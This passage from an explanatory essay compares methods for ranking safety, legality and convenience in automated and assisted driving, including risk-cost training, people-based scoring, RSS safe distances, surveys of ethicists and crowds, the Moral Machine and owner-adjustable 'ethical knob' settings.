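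Their estimate of probability is less convincing. The software estimates a collision probability only if the car's planned position overlaps the other road user's average predicted position. This saves a lot of computation, but it gives a plan to pass a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare a collision probability of zero, although a cyclist can easily wobble by more than that.

The cost of a plan combines three terms, each with its own weight:

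- the average risk across everyone involved
- the average difference in risk between pairs of people
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is

The term for equality can favour a plan that is worse for one person and better for no one, a problem philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a plan gives a driver a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist 0.03. The average is 0.02 and the difference is 0.02, so the total is 0.04 if both terms have a weight of 1. A second plan raises the driver's risk to 0.03 and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. The average is now 0.03 and the difference is zero, so the total falls to 0.03 and the second plan ranks higher. A designer can avoid this by giving equality a small enough weight, or by using it only to choose between plans with the same average risk.

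### Training a driving policy with a risk cost

Li and Okhrin used this cost to train a driving policy rather than applying it to each plan on the road. The policy is software that turns sensor data into a target speed and position. It learned by trial and error in a simulator that replayed 1,300 traffic scenes recorded in American cities by the driverless car company Waymo. It earned rewards for progress and smooth driving, and training had to keep the expected total risk cost below a limit.

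A limit of this kind constrains only the average risk, so a policy can satisfy it with very low risk in most scenes and high risk in a few.

The researchers then tested the policy on 75 scenes not used in training. The "selfish" version included only the risk to the car itself, and the standard version had no risk term.

| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
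| Selfish, strictest limit | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical, strictest limit | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Ethical, risk as a penalty instead of a limit | 0.158 | 0.045 |

The ethical policy cut the risk to others by 82 per cent compared with the standard one. It was also safer for the car itself than the selfish policy, although the selfish policy was slightly safer for the car at the loosest of the three limits that Li and Okhrin tried. Most of the improvement came from penalising risk at all. Even the selfish policy cut the risk to others by 75 per cent, because avoiding crashes to protect the car also avoids crashes into other people.

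In one scene, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The standard policy tried to overtake with very little room, and the ethical one stayed behind.

The test used the same measure of risk that the policy had learned to reduce, so the results would look just as impressive if the measure were flawed, as in the case of the cyclist with ten centimetres to spare. Li and Okhrin also assumed perfect sensors, and they predicted the paths of pedestrians and cyclists by adding noise to the paths those people really took, which no car could know in advance. The ethical policy's results varied widely between scenes, with an average of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.074. A count of crashes and near misses with imperfect sensors would be better evidence.

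The reward also contains some debatable judgments. It deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting a vehicle, and 15 for leaving the road. The separate risk cost is meant to correct for this, but the system's moral priorities then depend mostly on the limit set for that cost.

For an assisted car, the bigger gap is that risk covers only two of the five considerations. A driver's wish to choose her own speed affects people's chance of injury only through the speed she chooses, so the formula leaves out the wish itself.

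### Scoring plans by people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues include such wishes by scoring each path according to the reasons of the people it affects. Their example is a car behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal, with no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to get on, and the cyclist wants room and doesn't want a car behind her for long. Each person gives each path a score between 0 and 1, averaged over the time it takes. The total is

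S = B × (w₁ × policymaker's score + w₂ × driver's score + w₃ × cyclist's score)

The weights w add up to 1. B is a balance factor that equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any person's weight is 0.

When the duties were weighted equally, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked best of the four paths and staying behind ranked worst. Overtaking may be reasonable here, but hardly anyone would defend doing so with the smallest gap.

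The scoring functions may explain why it won. Each score decays at the same rate, 0.2 per unit, whether the unit is a metre or a second. Passing the cyclist one metre closer than she likes lowers her score to 0.82, and so does following her for one second too long. Following her for ten seconds too long lowers that part of her score to 0.14. Averaging over time also reduces the effect of a close pass, which is brief, while waiting lowers both the driver's and the cyclist's scores for as long as it lasts.

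The balance factor can't correct this because it depends only on the weights. For any given weights, it multiplies all four totals by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Suryana and colleagues stress that small changes to the weights can change which path wins. They present the method as a way to expose such conflicts, not as permission to break the law. It does that well, but to choose a path, it would need to exclude any that leave less than a minimum gap before scoring the rest.

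Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, also start from the people affected, but consider only their claims to safety. They think a car can satisfy all these claims at once in ordinary driving, so it needs a ranking only when it can't, as in an unavoidable crash. This is too optimistic once other reasons count, because conflicts like the one over the slow cyclist happen every day. They think such a ranking might include a rule that always puts child pedestrians before passengers. That rule strictly ranks people instead of duties, and it is hard to reconcile with the German ethics commission's ban on choosing victims by age.

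### A probable small breach or an improbable death

GenEth's scores treat outcomes as certain, but a car usually has to compare a certain outcome with an unlikely one. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and the car could give him more room by crossing an empty solid line. Crossing would certainly be 2 points worse on lane keeping. Staying in lane carries a small probability, *p*, of hitting him, which would be 4 points worse on harm.

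With the weights used above, crossing carries a penalty of 2 × 2 = 4 and avoids an expected penalty of 4 × 5 × *p* = 20*p*. The car therefore crosses only if the probability of hitting him is above 20 per cent. This threshold is absurd, although the same weights fit all six cases. To make the car cross for a risk of one in 10,000, harm would need 5,000 times the weight of lane keeping. Designers can't work out that ratio from cases with certain outcomes, so they would have to ask ethicists about risks as well.

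A strict ordering with harm on top gives too much weight to tiny risks, because even a one in a billion chance of injury outweighs any breach of the lower duties. The software could ignore very small probabilities, but they add up. If it makes ten decisions a second and ignores any risk below one in a million, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each carried a separate risk just under the threshold, the chance of an injury would be about 3.5 per cent an hour. The limit should therefore apply to the total risk over an hour or a journey, not to each decision.

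### Fixed distances instead of probabilities

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a method for deciding how to drive without estimating such probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that test driving alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Human driving in the United States causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and would have to start again after any change to the software. Even then, a system that caused one death per billion hours would have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a death.

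RSS sets out five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, give right of way instead of taking it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. The developers turn these into exact requirements. For a car following another in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the car in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the most that the car behind might accelerate during it. That car then brakes at b or harder, and the car in front brakes at no more than B. The formula gives the distance that the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, minus the distance that the front car covers while braking.

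Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The safe distance is 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres. If both cars are travelling at 130 km/h, it is 109 metres, or a gap of three seconds.

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking at b or harder within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

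The proof doesn't use the probability that the front car will brake. RSS provides full protection against events within its assumptions and none against events outside them, so the assumptions set a threshold for what the car must prepare for. This threshold is at least easy to understand, and a regulator can discuss whether to assume braking of 8 metres per second squared much more easily than whether to give harm a weight of 5 or 5,000.

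Choosing the numbers for the formula still means trading safety against convenience. Assuming that the car in front could stop instantly would raise the safe distance at 50 km/h from 23 metres to 35. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that an overcautious car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. But if the formula assumed that the car in front would brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, and it braked at 8, the guarantee would no longer hold.

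RSS also checks the car's distance from each other vehicle separately and does not account for collisions between other vehicles. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argue that this permits a car to help cause such collisions. For example, a car that keeps braking may make the car behind it brake too, and a third car may then hit the second from behind. They express this in a formal logic of obligation, in which choosing not to refrain from an act is equivalent to doing it.

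The formal argument covers less than the example, because in their logic a car brings about an accident only if its choice guarantees one, and repeated braking only makes an accident more likely. But the example is a good objection by itself. Requiring a safe gap in front doesn't limit how suddenly a car may brake when other drivers are close behind, so a designer who adopts RSS would still need a separate rule for considerate braking.

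## Whose judgment should settle the ranking?

For any ranking method, somebody has to choose the weights, the order of the rules or how hard to assume other cars will brake. Carmakers now make most of these choices, within limits that regulators set. Ethicists, the public and the car's owner could each have a larger part in them.

### Ethicists

Ethicists have practice in noticing when two verdicts contradict each other or when a verdict rests on prejudice. But different ethicists accept rival theories, as Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. Philosophers' intuitions may also reflect unusual lives and can shift with the wording of a question.

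GenEth's test involved only five ethicists. A group at North Carolina State University has since surveyed hundreds about everyday driving. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, the philosopher Veljko Dubljević says that accidents often stem from small decisions, such as driving five miles an hour over the limit. The group expects people to judge a driver by the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver followed the rules, and the outcome.

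*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read two short stories and rated, from 1 to 10, how acceptable the driver's conduct was. In one story, a caring or abusive parent rushing a child to school meets a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. In the other, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. He obeys or ignores a stop sign, and either arrives safely or has an accident. Each story had eight versions, covering every combination of the driver's character, action and outcome.

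In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 457 ethicists. About half read the stories and the rest watched them as animated videos. The researchers also showed 146 students videos of five everyday situations on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how many points each factor added to the average rating (for the students, their personal rating).

| Factor | Philosophers, text (2025) | Ethicists, text (2026) | Ethicists, video (2026) | Students, video (2026) |
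|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Keeping the rules | 2.7 | −1.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Good outcome | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers also sorted participants into schools of moral theory by whether they cared most about character, duties or consequences. A participant's school made no significant difference to how much each factor counted. Dubljević went too far in concluding that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions". Philosophers varied more within each school than between schools, and only 37 of the 274 put duties first, so the study could easily have missed a difference. The three factors also explained very little of the variation in ratings of the cat story, so most of the 2025 evidence comes from a single story about a parent at a yellow light.

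The results on obeying traffic rules are a bigger problem. Philosophers who read the stories in 2025 rated law-abiding drivers 2.7 points higher, while ethicists who read almost the same text for the later study rated them 1.4 points lower. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation, though they suggest that readers may have seen the violations as trivial. A designer who based the weight for traffic rules on the second group's ratings would reward drivers for ignoring stop signs.

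Character had the largest effect on participants' judgments of the 2026 videos, but an assisted driving system can't tell a caring parent from an abusive one, and it ought to brake for both. Participants also knew how each story ended, while a car has to act on risks. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk.

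### People who rate driving

One reason to consult the public about the ranking is that they have to live with the cars. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a democracy, a policy's fit with public preferences counts in its favour, though other reasons can outweigh it. One objection is that majorities have often been badly wrong. *Machine Ethics* adds that parents would be indignant if schools taught children to be good by imitating the majority.

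For ordinary driving, researchers can at least ask people about specific manoeuvres. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues, most of whom worked at the driverless car company Motional, showed 65 people pairs of simulated videos in which a car got through the same traffic in two different ways. Viewers picked the more reasonable drive in each pair, giving 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs from 92 traffic scenes. The researchers then scored each drive on 14 rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying in lane, and checked how often various ranking methods picked the drive that the crowd preferred.

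| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Ranked rules, which experts wrote without seeing the answers | 78.4% |
| Weighted sum, fitted to the answers | 79.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote), fitted to the answers | 82.3% |
| The median viewer | 84.1% |

The ranked rules left 118 pairs unranked, and a small decision tree ranked those. The median viewer disagreed with the crowd on about one pair in six, so no method could have come close to 100 per cent agreement. On 180 pairs, the viewers split 60 to 40 or closer.

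The ranked rules and the weighted sum have almost the same score, but they make different mistakes. In one pair of videos, the car hit a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 viewers, 29 preferred the video where it hit the vehicle. The ranked rules also rated that video better, but the weighted sum and the random forest rated it worse. In another pair, the car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in one video and passed much too close to a vehicle on its right in the other. All 14 viewers preferred the first, but the ranked rules rated the close pass better because driving on the correct side ranked higher. Helou and colleagues suggest using ratings like these to set a threshold for ignoring small violations.

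Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, sorted a longer list of rules into groups and ranked the groups. Their ranking agreed with the same crowd 81 per cent of the time, and agreement rose to between 85 and 86 per cent when they chose a separate order for each scene. Part of that gain is probably luck, because a scene has only about 18 pairs on average and the software apparently picked the best of up to 24 orders using the same answers it was then scored on.

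In one scene, several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the standard order has the car change lanes to give them more room. Most viewers wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had chosen to come that close. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rules should make a distinction they had missed, between the car moving close to someone and someone moving close to the car.

Two studies involving the chip maker NVIDIA used recordings of real driving. One of them, *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined 663 pairs of paths in which staying in lane conflicted with making progress. One path in each pair came from a trained human driver. The only judge, the paper's main author, preferred the human's path in 92 per cent of the pairs, including some where the driver left the lane and some where the driver stayed in it.

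In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 33,577 two-second clips of human driving that had scored badly on a standard set of rules. Human judges found about 85 per cent of them reasonable. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable clip, the standard score was higher for the reasonable one only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That rose to 79 per cent when an AI model first selected the rules relevant to the scene, for instance by dropping the lane rule when the car had to move round an obstacle.

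This is fairly good evidence that people want a flexible lane rule, but much weaker evidence about speed. NVIDIA's seven rules don't include the speed limit, and Helou and colleagues admit that viewers find speed hard to judge from a simulation. Their videos also contained no cyclists, and none of these studies examined when a car should overrule its driver.

Helou and colleagues accepted only viewers who had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. That makes sense for judging driving skill, but it excludes children and other non-drivers, even though the cars expose them to risk when they walk or cycle.

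### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should kill when somebody had to die, is a much larger survey but much less useful here. Respondents most strongly preferred saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

A designer cannot work out from any of this how much room to give a cyclist or when to let a driver exceed the limit. The car in the survey has no driver to overrule, and both of its options lead to certain deaths. The survey's closest result to lane keeping, a preference for the car to carry on rather than swerve, was the weakest of the nine preferences it found. Goodall argues in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) that real cars have to balance risks using uncertain information, which is impossible when both outcomes are certain. LaCroix argues in *Moral Dilemmas for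 Moral Machines* (2022) that people who use such dilemmas to validate a car's software misunderstand why philosophers invented them.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the survey, accept that real crashes involve more than two options. Their *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* replies that realistic crashes would make it hard to separate the effects of different factors. Mind Matters (2020) quotes this reply and calls it a fallacy. The reply seems a fair defence of the experimental method, because psychologists find out what matters to people by changing one thing at a time. But the survey mostly changed the victims' traits. The same method could give a designer of lane keeping far more useful answers by varying the gap to a cyclist, the type of lane marking or whether the driver looks awake.

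*Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* offers another defence, which is that people care about these dilemmas when deciding whether to adopt a driverless car. That gives carmakers a reason to have an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer should come from a vote, and the paper deliberately leaves that question aside. Participants also tended to spare people of high social status or healthy weight, and Savulescu and colleagues argue that some preferences should have no influence on policy, however strong they are.

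### Owners and the "ethical knob"

If people disagree, perhaps each owner should decide. In 2017, legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" for driverless cars. The user could turn it towards protecting passengers or towards protecting other people, or set it in the middle to count everyone equally.

The case for the knob is that drivers already make this choice. In an emergency, a driver may protect herself or take a risk to spare someone else, and the law sometimes excuses her for putting her own life first. A fixed setting would shift that decision from her to a company. With a knob, she also remains responsible for what she chose.

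The main objection is that the people outside the car bear the risk and have no say in the setting. Owners would probably not choose generously on their behalf. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, reports six online studies in which participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred for themselves a car that protected its passengers at all costs. Savulescu and colleagues report that willingness to buy, on a scale from 1 to 100, was 50 for a car that protected the buyer and their family and 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

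Letting owners choose the setting can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that in a town where everybody owns a car, the selfish setting cuts an owner's own risk of death by one in a million a year but adds three in a million to other people's combined risk. Each owner is safer choosing it, whatever the rest do, but if they all choose it, everyone's risk rises by two in a million. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for one compulsory setting in 2017 on similar grounds. People who never drive have an even stronger complaint, because the selfish setting adds to their risk without benefiting them.

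Contissa and his colleagues were writing about unavoidable crashes in driverless cars, but assisted cars already have milder versions of the knob. In *Here's a Terrible Idea*, Lin (2014) argued against adjustable ethics settings and noted that some cars could already brake or change lanes by themselves to avoid a crash. Tesla's speed offset is a clear example of a setting that saves the driver time but puts pedestrians at greater risk.

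Other settings, such as an earlier collision warning or a vibration instead of a beep, impose very little on anyone but the owner. A sensible rule would let owners make the car more protective of other people than the standard setting, but never less. This rule would cover only settings chosen in advance, not the momentary override.

### Regulators and carmakers

Savulescu and colleagues conclude from the problem of selfish settings that driverless cars need laws. Only a regulator can bind every carmaker at once, so that no company loses sales by protecting pedestrians. Another argument, from fairness, goes back to Immanuel Kant. When equals reasonably disagree about their rights, none of them may impose an answer on the rest, so they need a public authority that acts for all of them.

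Actual regulators fall short of this. They work slowly, and industry has more time and money to spend on them than pedestrians do. When a UN working party decided how freely drivers should be able to exceed the speed limit, it chose the option carmakers preferred, over the objections of Norway and a safety group. Regulators also can't foresee every situation, so they leave many decisions to the companies.

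Carmakers know best what their sensors can detect, and they can correct a bad rule with a software update faster than a regulator can act. But their customers are the people inside the car, so they may favor them over people outside it. Carmakers' choices are also hard for outsiders to examine and may reflect the opinions of very few people; Song and colleagues' study, for example, had a single judge. Requiring carmakers to publish their order of priorities, with examples of how the car applies it, would at least let cyclists object before a crash.

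Savulescu and colleagues propose combining these sources of judgment. Policymakers would collect public attitudes, then look for the policy that best fits those attitudes, people's behaviour and ethical principles. Public opinion would count most where ethicists reasonably disagree and much less where they agree.

Combining public ratings with review by ethicists could work well for deciding how much room a car should leave when it passes a cyclist. A regulator could have drivers, cyclists and people who do neither rate videos of passes at different distances and speeds. Ethicists could check the answers for inconsistencies, such as accepting a narrower gap for a cyclist in scruffy clothes. The regulator would then set a minimum gap, and carmakers would have to show on a test track that lane keeping never pushes a car closer to a cyclist than that.

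Drivers' votes should count for less on speeding. Most drivers might well vote for a generous tolerance above the limit, but few ethical theories would let them put a child at risk to save a minute.
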